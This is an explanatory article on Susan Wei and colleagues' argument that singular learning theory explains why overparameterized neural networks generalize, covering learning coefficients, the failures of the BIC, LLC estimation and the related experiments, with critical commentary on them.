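# Susan Wei's argument that singularity explains why overparameterized neural networks generalize

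## What is a singular model, and why does classical statistics fail for neural networks?

Susan Wei, a statistician at Monash University, and several co-authors argue that neural networks are what statisticians call singular models, and that singularity explains why a network with far more adjustable parameters than its task needs can still predict well. The classical formula for scoring a model's complexity assumes that the model is not singular, and it gives a far too high figure for a large network. They replace it with one from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry.

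Wei received a PhD in statistics from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014, taught at the University of Melbourne from 2018 and moved to Monash in December 2024. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) set out the argument in a preprint, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and then Wei's colleague at Melbourne, is listed first among its six authors, with a note of equal contribution. Wei is first and corresponding author of the journal version, published under the same title (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2022). Both versions conclude that singularities are "necessary" for a network with many parameters to have low generalization error, meaning that its predictions on new data stay close to the truth.

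The statistical core of this argument dates back to at least 1999, when Watanabe held that layered models learn better than regular ones under Bayesian estimation. Murfet and Wei's group presented their paper as an invitation to a theory that deep learning researchers had mostly overlooked.

Wei's *Recent & Upcoming Talks* lists nine talks with "degeneracy" in the title between June 2024 and April 2025. *Séminaire exceptionnel (Susan WEI, jeudi 13 juin)* (2024), a notice from CEREMADE, a mathematics department in Paris, includes the abstract of one of them. The abstract describes joint work with Murfet and the doctoral students Edmund Lau and Zach Furman that aims to reconcile the complexity of deep learning with the principle of parsimony. Six of the seven talks listed after April 2025 concern transformers, the networks behind language models, treated as Bayesian predictors.

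### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard image networks on the result without changing any settings. An Inception-type network with 1,649,402 parameters learned the random labels with 100% accuracy but scored 9.78% on test images, which is about chance. Trained on the true labels without explicit regularization, the same network also fit its training data perfectly, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a bigger network fit about a million random labels with 95.20% accuracy.

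Only the labels changed between the two CIFAR10 runs. A complexity measure that depends only on the network therefore has the same value in both, and cannot explain why one run generalized and the other did not. Zhang and colleagues made this point about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it should be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the resulting error bound useless. They drew the same conclusion about the VC dimension, another measure of how flexible a class of functions is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain more generally that classical learning theory gives guarantees that hold for every function in a class at once. These guarantees weaken as the class grows richer, and become vacuous for deep networks. In August 2026 they still treat the puzzle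 as open.

Classical methods that score a model by counting its parameters assume that the model is regular. The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't make this assumption, and they fail for neural networks because they must cover the worst function that the network could compute. Murfet and colleagues therefore move a little too quickly when they cite the random-label result and then offer the distinction between regular and singular models as the way to understand why classical measures fail.

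### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of distributions p(y|x, w) that assigns a probability to each possible output y, given an input x and a vector w of d parameters. A common way to turn a network that computes f(x, w) into such a model is to add normal noise of variance 1 to its output. The data come from an unknown true distribution q(y|x), with inputs drawn from q(x). A Bayesian also needs a prior φ(w), which specifies how plausible each parameter vector is before any data arrive.

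The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

K(w) = E[ log q(y|x) − log p(y|x, w) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and outputs drawn from the true distribution. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the true outputs are f₀(x) plus the same normal noise, for some function f₀, then K(w) is half the average squared gap between f(x, w) and f₀(x). Parameters with K(w) = 0 are called true parameters, and there may be many.

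The Fisher information matrix I(w) has d rows and d columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of (∂ log p/∂wᵢ)·(∂ log p/∂wⱼ). With normal noise and a single output, this becomes the average over inputs of (∂f/∂wᵢ)·(∂f/∂wⱼ). For any direction v in parameter space, vᵀI(w)v is then the average squared rate at which the output changes as the parameters move along v. The matrix is positive definite when this number is positive for every direction, so every small movement of the parameters changes the output. At a true parameter, the matrix also equals the Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives, so it describes how steeply K curves upward.

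A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Ordinary linear regression is regular as long as no input is a linear combination of the others.

Breaking only the first condition can be harmless. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, but the two versions are usually separate points in parameter space, so a statistician can study the neighborhood of one and ignore the other. A continuous path of parameters that all give the same distribution is more serious, because then the Fisher matrix loses rank.

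Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, makes the definition also depend on the true distribution. The case is regular if K has a single minimum with a positive definite Hessian, so the same network can be regular for some data and singular for other data. Singular models are common under either definition. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, lists neural networks, normal mixtures, matrix factorizations, Boltzmann machines and Markov models with hidden states as examples.

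### Singularity in a network with two parameters

Take the smallest network that shows the effect, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), with one hidden neuron, one incoming weight b and one outgoing weight a. If a = 0, the output is zero for every input and b can take any value. If b = 0, the output is again zero and a is free. The derivatives are

∂f/∂a = tanh(bx)  and  ∂f/∂b = a·x·sech²(bx)

The diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix are therefore the averages of tanh²(bx) and of a²x²·sech⁴(bx), and the off-diagonal entry is the average of a·x·tanh(bx)·sech²(bx). If only a is zero, the first diagonal entry is the only nonzero entry, so the rank falls from two to one. The rank is also one if only b is zero, because only the second diagonal entry remains. If both are zero, the whole matrix is zero.

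Suppose now that the truth is the zero function, so that the data are pure noise. The true parameters form a cross made of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Near the center, K is approximately ½·a²b² times the average of x². On an arm of the cross, away from the center, K rises quadratically as one moves off the arm and stays at zero along it. At the center, a quadratic bowl does not fit K because every second derivative vanishes, and K grows only as the fourth power of the distance along the diagonal.

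The difficulty disappears if the data come from 2·tanh(x). The only true parameters are then (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the Fisher matrix is positive definite at both, and classical theory works well near each. The problem arises when the network is larger than the true function requires. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine when the True Parameters*, Watanabe and Amari study the general form a·f(b, x) and observe that singularities usually correspond to smaller models contained in the larger one. They add that real data seldom come from exactly a singularity, but often come from near one.

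### Why every ReLU network is singular

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU) are singular whatever the true distribution is. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any α > 0. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Because this holds for every positive α, a continuous path of equivalent parameters runs through almost any setting of the weights.

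Murfet and colleagues turn this symmetry into a proof. Differentiating along the path gives, for each hidden neuron,

Σ w_in·(∂f/∂w_in) + b·(∂f/∂b) − Σ w_out·(∂f/∂w_out) = 0

where the sums run over the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and b is its bias. This is a linear relation among the derivatives of f. The Fisher matrix consists of averaged products of those same derivatives, so its rows obey the same relation and its determinant is zero. The argument needs only one hidden neuron with a nonzero incoming weight or bias. At a true parameter the Hessian of K is degenerate for the same reason.

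However, rescaling removes only one direction per hidden neuron. A ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and one output has 21 parameters, and the symmetry reduces the number of effective directions to 16. That reduction is too small to explain the success of deep learning, and fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector would remove the redundancy. The paper itself describes rescaling as just one source of degeneracy. It is therefore easy to prove that ReLU networks are singular, but much harder to determine how singular they are. Watanabe notes that the rank of the Hessian after training is far below the number of parameters, which is one sign that the networks may be very singular.

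### Where the Bayesian information criterion goes wrong

Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over the prior:

Z = ∫ exp(−n·L(w)) · φ(w) dw

Here n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average negative log likelihood, the usual training loss. The negative logarithm of Z is the free energy, and statisticians prefer the model with the lower free energy. For a neural network, the integral is over thousands or millions of dimensions, so they approximate it.

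The Laplace approximation starts at the best-fitting parameter ŵ and replaces the loss with a quadratic bowl, L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is the Hessian of the loss at ŵ. The integrand is then a Gaussian, whose integral has a closed form:

Z ≈ exp(−n·L(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H)

Taking the negative logarithm gives n·L(ŵ) + (d/2)·log n, plus terms in det H, the prior and 2π that do not grow with n. Dropping those terms leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which textbooks often print as twice this expression. A better fit lowers n·L(ŵ), and each parameter adds ½·log n.

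The BIC penalty is very large for a modern network. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues would score about 8.9 million even if it fit the data perfectly and the first term were zero. A model with no parameters, which gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, scores 50,000·log 10, or about 115,000. Lower scores are better, so the BIC ranks random guessing above a network that classifies 86% of new images correctly, because the network's score is nearly eighty times higher.

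Wei and colleagues reply that this reasoning contains "a serious mathematical error". The error is in the division by √(det H). The Gaussian integral splits into d integrals, one along each axis of the bowl, and each equals √(2π/(n·hᵢ)), where hᵢ is the curvature along axis i. Each integral shrinks as 1/√n, which gives the penalty of ½·log n per parameter. If hᵢ = 0, the formula divides by zero. The true integral along an exactly flat direction is the width that the prior allows, which does not shrink as data accumulate, so the direction adds nothing to the penalty. A direction in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic adds something, but less than ½·log n. Counting ½·log n for all d parameters therefore overstates the complexity of a singular model.

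The Gaussian approximation still fails when the curvature is small but positive. In the tanh example with pure noise, random scatter in the data will normally push ŵ off the cross and make H invertible, but the posterior, the distribution over parameters after seeing the data, still stretches along the arms, a shape no Gaussian centered on ŵ has. For ReLU networks, Murfet and Wei's group conclude that dividing by the determinant of K's Hessian at a true parameter is never valid, which also counts against some explanations of why flat minima generalize.

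They also tried the Laplace approximation on small simulated networks. They froze the early layers at their trained values and computed a posterior for the 18 weights of the last two layers, using either Laplace or Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. They then measured the slope of prediction error plotted against 1/n, where lower is better. With Laplace on both layers, the degenerate Hessian made the computation unstable and they got no finite slope, as the theory predicts. But Laplace also did badly on the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound. In one configuration its slope was about 2,155, against 6.4 for sampling and 10.7 for the ordinary trained network. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so with normal noise and a normal prior their posterior is exactly Gaussian, and Laplace should have been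 close to perfect. Something other than singularity must have gone wrong there, so the experiment only weakly supports a point that the algebra already establishes.

Watanabe's criterion for singular models, n·L + λ·log n, corrects the BIC by replacing d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which may be much smaller. Whether a large network scores well then depends on how small λ is. Unlike d/2, λ can also change with the true distribution, so the same network can have a different penalty for real labels than for random ones.

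## How can singularity let a large network generalize?

How small the learning coefficient λ is depends on the shape of K, the divergence from the truth, around the true parameters.

### Measuring complexity by volume

The learning coefficient measures how fast the set of good parameters shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Take all parameters with K(w) below a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be their volume, weighted by the prior. As ε goes to zero,

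V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, called the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m = 1, the log factor disappears and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put this in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error.

In a regular model, K is a quadratic bowl near its minimum. The region K < ε is then an ellipsoid whose d axes are each proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If K is quadratic in d′ directions and exactly flat in the others, the region shrinks only in those d′ directions as ε decreases, and λ = d′/2. Here λ is still half a parameter count, but the count excludes redundant parameters. λ can be even lower where K rises more slowly than a quadratic.

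Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two parameters each. For w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross with arms along both axes, and λ = 1/4. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, then at ε = 0.0001 the disc fills about 0.008% of the square and the cross fills 19%. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, but the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

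When K is a product of powers, as in w₁²w₂⁴, and the prior is flat, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, which gives 1/4 here. Most functions are not products of powers, but Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn any analytic K into one locally. λ is then the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) across the new coordinates, where 2k is a coordinate's exponent in K and h is its exponent in the factor by which the change stretches volume. For the disc, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Suitable coordinates are very hard to find for large models, and mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few families.

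### From volume to prediction error

If loss is measured relative to the truth, each parameter contributes about exp(−n·K(w)) to the marginal likelihood Z. This is nearly 1 when K(w) is far below 1/n and nearly 0 when K(w) is far above it, so Z is roughly V(1/n), the volume of the region K < 1/n. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. Restoring the fit and the log factor gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

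F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

Here w₀ is a true parameter, and the omitted terms stay bounded as n grows. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the BIC.

The same λ also controls the prediction error. Averaging the model's predictions over the posterior gives the Bayes predictive distribution. The probability it assigns to the next data point is the marginal likelihood of n + 1 points divided by that of n points. Its average log loss on a new point is therefore the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1. After subtracting the loss due to randomness that no model can predict, this increase is λ·log(n + 1) − λ·log n, or about λ/n. Watanabe proved that the average generalization error is λ/n to leading order, compared with d/(2n) in a regular model. If the model can express the true distribution, λ is at most d/2.

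For the Inception network that memorized random labels, d/(2n) is 16.5, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives an error of at most log 10, or 2.3. If λ were 3% of d/2, the predicted error would be 0.5. These figures are only illustrative, because λ is unknown for this network and the formulas describe a fixed model as n grows without limit.

Watanabe's theorems don't specify how large n must be, and they have other conditions. One is that the log of the ratio between the true and model probabilities must be analytic in the parameters, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Tanh networks meet this condition, but ReLU networks generally don't. Murfet and colleagues give a one-parameter ReLU example in which K has two continuous derivatives but not three.

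The truth must also be realizable, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. A weaker condition, relatively finite variance, can replace realizability. It requires that all the best parameters give the same distribution and that the average of r be at least some positive constant times the average of r², where r is the log ratio between that distribution and the model. The λ/n term then measures error beyond the best that the model can do. Lau and colleagues note that the condition holds automatically when a network of the same design generated the labels, but they consider it unclear whether it holds for real data.

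### Why a single set of weights does worse

The λ/n result is about predictions averaged over the posterior, but in practice most people train a network to one set of weights, usually with SGD. The standard single estimates, maximum likelihood and maximum a posteriori (MAP, the peak of the posterior), have an average error of C/n to leading order. In a regular model C = λ = d/2, so averaging makes no difference at this order. In a singular model, C depends on the maximum, over the whole set of true parameters, of a random function that describes how much of the noise in the training data the model can fit near each one. A single estimate selects the true parameter near which the model can fit the most noise, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over many. Murfet and colleagues therefore say that C is generally larger than λ, and Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks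 via Resolution of Singularities*, add that it can be much larger.

Murfet and colleagues also used their experiment with frozen early layers to test whether averaging over only the last layers is enough to help. They generated the data from a small ReLU network with random weights and trained a network of the same design by full-batch gradient descent. They then sampled the weights of either the last layer (9 weights) or the last two layers. The table gives the slope of prediction error against 1/n over 30 training sets (lower is better).

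| Hidden layers in the frozen part | Activation between the last two layers | Single estimate | Sampling one layer | Sampling two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.71 | 6.41 | 9.71 |
| 5 | none | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling beat the single estimate in all four configurations, while the Laplace approximation of the last layer had slopes above 1,000 in each. Murfet and colleagues had expected sampling two layers to beat sampling one, because it is closer to full Bayesian prediction. Sampling two layers was clearly better only in the last row, and much worse in the first. When they trained the single estimate on small batches instead, sampling one layer did better than sampling two in most configurations. They suspect that the singular shape of the two-layer posterior made it hard to sample.

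These gains are hard to attribute to singularity. The last layer alone is a linear regression, which is normally a regular model, so in theory, averaging over it should give no leading-order benefit. Yet sampling only this layer lowered the slope in every configuration. The authors trained the single estimate on squared error alone, while the sampler also used a normal prior that pulls weights toward zero. This difference may explain part of the gain.

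They also repeated the experiment with a true distribution that the network could not match exactly, and reported the same conclusion. But for the deeper networks, a straight line in 1/n explained at most 28% of the variation for sampling and single estimates. The preprint also prints identical slopes for full-batch and small-batch training, which looks like a copying error. None of these runs tested the λ/n formula, because λ was unknown. In the journal version, Murfet and colleagues wrote that they knew of experimental checks only for reduced rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer.

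Sampling from the posterior is too slow for large networks, so many practitioners use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. With the exact posterior, the same coefficient λ appears in the free energy and the prediction error. Wei and Lau explain that a variational approximation generally has a different coefficient for each, so a low free energy does not guarantee good predictions. They also used singular learning theory to design a better family. The posterior takes a standard form in the coordinates that resolve the singularities, so they started from a generalized gamma distribution, which has a similar form, and trained an invertible network to learn the change of coordinates. They tested this on models with up to 560 parameters. For ReLU and linear networks, the gamma starting point reached a lower free energy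 than the usual Gaussian when the invertible network was small. The Gaussian sometimes did better for tanh networks, and for ReLU networks the lower free energy did not always bring lower prediction error.

### A simpler truth costs less

In the two-parameter network a·tanh(bx), λ depends on the truth. If the truth is zero, K is a²b² times a positive factor. Both exponents are 2, so λ = 1/2, and both parameters give this value, so m = 2. If the truth is a nonzero curve such as 2·tanh(x), the network is regular near the true parameters, and λ = 1. With n = 1000, log n is 6.9, so the penalty λ·log n is about 3.5 for the zero truth and 6.9 for the nonzero one. The log log n term lowers the first by another 1.9. The BIC penalty is 6.9 in both cases. The same network therefore has a lower penalty and a lower expected error when the truth is simpler.

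The value λ = 1 may become apparent only with a lot of data. Wei and Lau plotted this network's posterior for a nonzero true curve, and it was still far from Gaussian after 5,000 examples. A true curve close to zero should therefore behave like a simpler one until there is a lot of data.

The savings grow as the network gets wider. A tanh network with one input, H hidden neurons and no biases has 2H parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = H. If the truth is zero, a formula that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe proved gives

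λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)

where i is the largest whole number with i² ≤ H. When H is a perfect square this equals √H/2, so a network four times as wide has only twice the λ. With 280 hidden neurons and 560 parameters, λ is 8.36 instead of 280. This is an extreme case, because the zero function needs no neurons at all. Wei and Lau also list a linear network with 560 parameters whose truth uses every hidden unit, and there λ is 152.

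Depth can have a similar effect. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives exact coefficients for linear networks of any depth. Suppose every layer has ten units and no biases. A network with one weight matrix has 100 parameters and λ = 50. A network with ten weight matrices has 1,000 parameters but still computes only linear maps from ten inputs to ten outputs. If the true map has full rank, λ stays at 50, so the 900 extra parameters add nothing to the leading penalty. If the true map is zero, λ falls to 27.5. Aoyagi sees this decline as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. For ReLU networks, the exact formula covers only one hidden layer.

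### The ReLU experiment

Murfet and colleagues looked for the same effect in the 21-parameter ReLU network with five hidden neurons. The true networks had three, four or five active neurons, with weight vectors pointing in evenly spaced directions. They estimated λ by sampling from a posterior in which a factor β multiplies n·L. Lowering β flattens this posterior, and the average of n·L over the samples rises roughly in line with λ/β. Their estimate was the slope of this average against 1/β, measured with five values of β and 1,000 training examples.

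The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 as the truth grew more complex, whereas a regular model with 21 parameters would have a λ of 10.5. A smooth activation function that closely approximates the ReLU gave almost the same estimates. The estimates rise in the predicted order, but the steps of about 0.013 and 0.016 are smaller than five of the six reported standard deviations. The journal version adds that each estimate used three training sets, and it repeats the conclusion that λ rises with the complexity of the truth, which these results support only weakly.

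The estimates also seem far too low. When all five neurons are active, the rescaling symmetry leaves 16 effective directions, so λ is 8 if K is quadratic in all of them. Murfet and colleagues noticed the gap between 8 and the estimate of 0.555 and concluded that K is not quadratic there.

A direct calculation shows that it is. A neuron's derivatives are combinations of 1, x₁ and x₂ on the side of a line where the neuron is active, and zero on the other side. The five lines are all different and all cross the square of inputs, so the 15 functions, three per neuron, are linearly independent. The output bias adds a sixteenth. The Fisher matrix therefore has rank 16, and λ = 8. Aoyagi's formula, with each neuron counted as its own group, gives 3/2 per neuron, or 7.5 in total. It leaves out the output bias, which adds 1/2 and brings the total to 8.

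The wide prior may explain the low estimates. Every weight had a normal prior with standard deviation 50, so the weights that fit the truth have only a tiny share of the prior probability. With 1,000 examples and a low β, the samples may have stayed where all five neurons are switched off and the network outputs a constant. Only the output bias matters there, which would give a slope of about 1/2, close to all the estimates.

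The same calculation gives λ = 5 for three active neurons and 6.5 for four, so λ rises with the complexity of the truth, but in much larger steps than in the experiment. Spare neurons add nothing to λ because they stay off for every input in the square across a whole region of weights, and small changes within that region have no effect. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 4,001 parameters would still have a λ of at most 5 for the three-neuron truth. However, the terms that the free energy formula leaves out, though bounded as n grows, can increase with the number of spare neurons, because the prior may give little probability to all of them being off. With realistic amounts of data, those terms could matter more than λ·log n.

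## Does the theory hold for networks trained in practice?

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian prediction with unlimited data, but engineers usually train networks with SGD on a fixed dataset. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

One argument for connecting the theory to training in practice is that SGD with a constant step size often behaves roughly like a sampler from a posterior, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. But the two kinds of noise differ along flat directions. A posterior sampler adds noise in every direction, so it spreads out along flat ones. A lemma by Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, implies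 that at a global minimum that matches the truth, each training example has zero gradient along the directions where the Hessian is flat, so small-batch noise does not push the weights along them. Whether SGD still favors degenerate solutions is largely an experimental question, and answering it requires a way to measure the complexity of a single trained network.

### A learning coefficient for one set of weights

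The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w\*), applies the volume definition of λ to the neighborhood of one local minimum w\*. It replaces λ in the free energy of that neighborhood. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the posterior gives more probability to the neighborhood with the lower LLC, given enough data. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best parameters.

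Smooth changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged, unlike measures of flatness based on the Hessian, which can change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. However, the LLC can differ between weights that implement the same function. Muta and Imaizumi consider a linear network with three weight matrices and 23 parameters that outputs zero for every input. If one matrix is zero and the other two have full rank, their formulas give an LLC of 1 when the zero matrix is the last, 3/2 when it is the middle one, and 5/2 when it is the first.

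### Estimating the coefficient from nearby weights

Nobody can measure volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights and record how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of sampled nearby weights − loss at the trained weights), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²). The first term favors low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the trained weights.

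To see why this works, let e be the excess loss of a sampled point. If the volume of parameter space with excess loss below e grows as e^λ, then nβ·e follows a gamma distribution with shape λ and mean λ. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to this mean. This calculation ignores random scatter in the training loss, but even with that scatter, Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n makes the average of n·L over the samples match the free energy to leading order.

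The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch and changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2)·(−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w\* − w)) + noise of variance ε

where ε is now the step size. A sample costs about as much as one step of SGD.

This estimate relies on several shortcuts and may differ from the LLC itself. It uses a pull toward w\* instead of a sharp boundary, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC. They also use a minimum of the training loss, where the theory requires a minimum of the expected loss. If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the estimate is too low, and if they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, warns that standard SGLD may give plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious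 sign of trouble. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers also often use other values of β because the sampler behaves better.

### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks allow a direct check of LLC estimates, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues ran 545 experiments on randomly generated linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers, generating 100,000 or a million examples for each network. The estimates closely followed the exact values, both at the true weights and at weights that SGD had found. The formula gives the smallest LLC among all global minima, and Lau and colleagues assumed that a randomly chosen minimum would have nearly the same LLC.

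In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) ran independent tests with the same estimator. In a linear network that maps 100 inputs to 100 outputs through r hidden units, λ should be 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape, but its coefficients are 13% to 14% too low.

The estimates were less accurate for polynomial regression. It is a regular model, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval lets different coefficients give the same function, but two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. A more likely cause is that high powers of x are close to zero over most of the interval, so their coefficients barely affect the loss. Some of the polynomials also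 had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine. A low estimate is therefore not evidence of singularity, because nearly flat directions in a regular model can also produce one.

Exact local learning coefficients are known for few nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activation functions. The bound could show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is too low.

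### Training settings and test accuracy

Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR10. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, one at a time, with five runs per setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with higher test accuracy and lower LLC estimates. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, so they could not be distinguished by training loss.

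This pattern fits the view that implicit regularization steers SGD toward more degenerate solutions, which generalize better. But it does not show that a lower LLC causes better generalization. A higher learning rate changes many properties of a network, and any of them could raise accuracy while the LLC falls as a side effect. Testing whether the LLC is the cause would require changing it while holding the other properties fixed.

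The values are also only relative, because nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet. The estimates depend on the sampler's settings, which is why Lau and colleagues kept them fixed within each set of runs. In the learning rate experiment, the sampler took 3,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷. From the added noise alone, a direction with curvature 0.1 would contribute about 0.12 to the estimate instead of 0.5, because the sampler would not have time to spread out along it. The estimates therefore probably reflect how many directions are steep enough for the sampler to detect. This may be a useful measure of complexity, but it is not the exponent in Watanabe's theorems.

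In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked LLC estimates against a separate measure, compressibility, in much larger models. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing their weights at lower precision, the relationship was linear over much of training. Some agreement is expected because both quantities measure how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

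### Predicting how well a network adapts

In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei (2025) asked whether free energy predicts how well a trained network adapts to a new task. They trained ResNet18 on 64 classes of small images and estimated the free energy n·L + λ·log n around the final weights. They then fine-tuned each network on 20 other classes, either with 480 training images per class or in few-shot tasks with five classes and five images per class. The table compares free energy with geometric complexity, which reflects how sharply the network's output varies with its input, and neural collapse, which describes how tightly the final features cluster by class.

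| Measure on the original network | Correlation with fine-tuning accuracy | Correlation with few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Lower free energy correlated with higher accuracy. Free energy predicts accuracy slightly better than geometric complexity does for ordinary fine-tuning, and much better for few-shot tasks. As with the CIFAR10 results, the networks differed because researchers varied the training settings, so the correlations do not show that lower free energy causes higher accuracy.

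Munn and Wei also prove a bound that relates the two tasks. With m examples of the new task,

K₁ + λ₁·(log m)/m ≤ M·K₀ + D + λ₀·(log m)/m

K₀ is the trained weights' divergence from the truth on the original task, and K₁ is the lowest divergence on the new task among nearby weights. λ₀ and λ₁ are the LLCs for the two tasks. M is the largest ratio of an example's probability under the new task to its probability under the original one, and D does not depend on the weights. The bound holds if the trained weights are a local minimum of the expected loss on the original task, λ₁ is no larger than λ₀, and M is finite.

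Munn and Wei say that the bound is uninformative if the first task contains only horses and the second only cars, because M is then infinite. They try to avoid this by training on many more classes than they test on, but none of the 20 test classes is among the 64 training classes, so M seems to be infinite in their experiment too. If so, the bound does not support the correlations they found. They also acknowledge that they can rigorously link free energy to accuracy on the new task only if the adaptation is Bayesian, and that the estimate remains hard to compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

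### Changes during training

Wei co-wrote two studies that track the LLC during training. The first, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), examines tiny networks that must store more features than they have dimensions. It reports that the training loss fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps.

The free energy formula predicts a similar trade-off as data accumulate. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 lower than another's, but its LLC is 5 higher. The posterior puts more weight on the simpler solution until n reaches about 4,200, when 0.01·n overtakes 5·log n. During training, however, the number of steps grows while the dataset stays the same, so a sudden change need not be a Bayesian transition.

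The second study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), used LLC estimates to detect stages in the training of small language models, including the stage at which they learn to use earlier text in the prompt. *Math for AI safety* reports preliminary validation of this line of work, so far on relatively small networks. Both studies connect the LLC to changes in what a network has learned, but neither shows that networks with a lower LLC generalize better. In the toy model, the loss fell as the LLC rose.

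Grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize, is a more direct test. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to add numbers modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC estimate rose and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. They computed the estimate from the training data alone, so it provided information about generalization that training accuracy did not.

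Their other results fit the theory less well. Networks of every width generalized, but the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. In the ReLU calculation, by contrast, spare neurons add nothing to λ, and they conclude that their wider networks are not small ones with redundant neurons. For a typical solution that uses all K neurons to add numbers modulo p, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, which is 80,896 when K = 1,024 and p = 53. The network has 162,816 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have a λ of 81,408. By this formula, the network generalizes with almost no reduction in λ from singularity.

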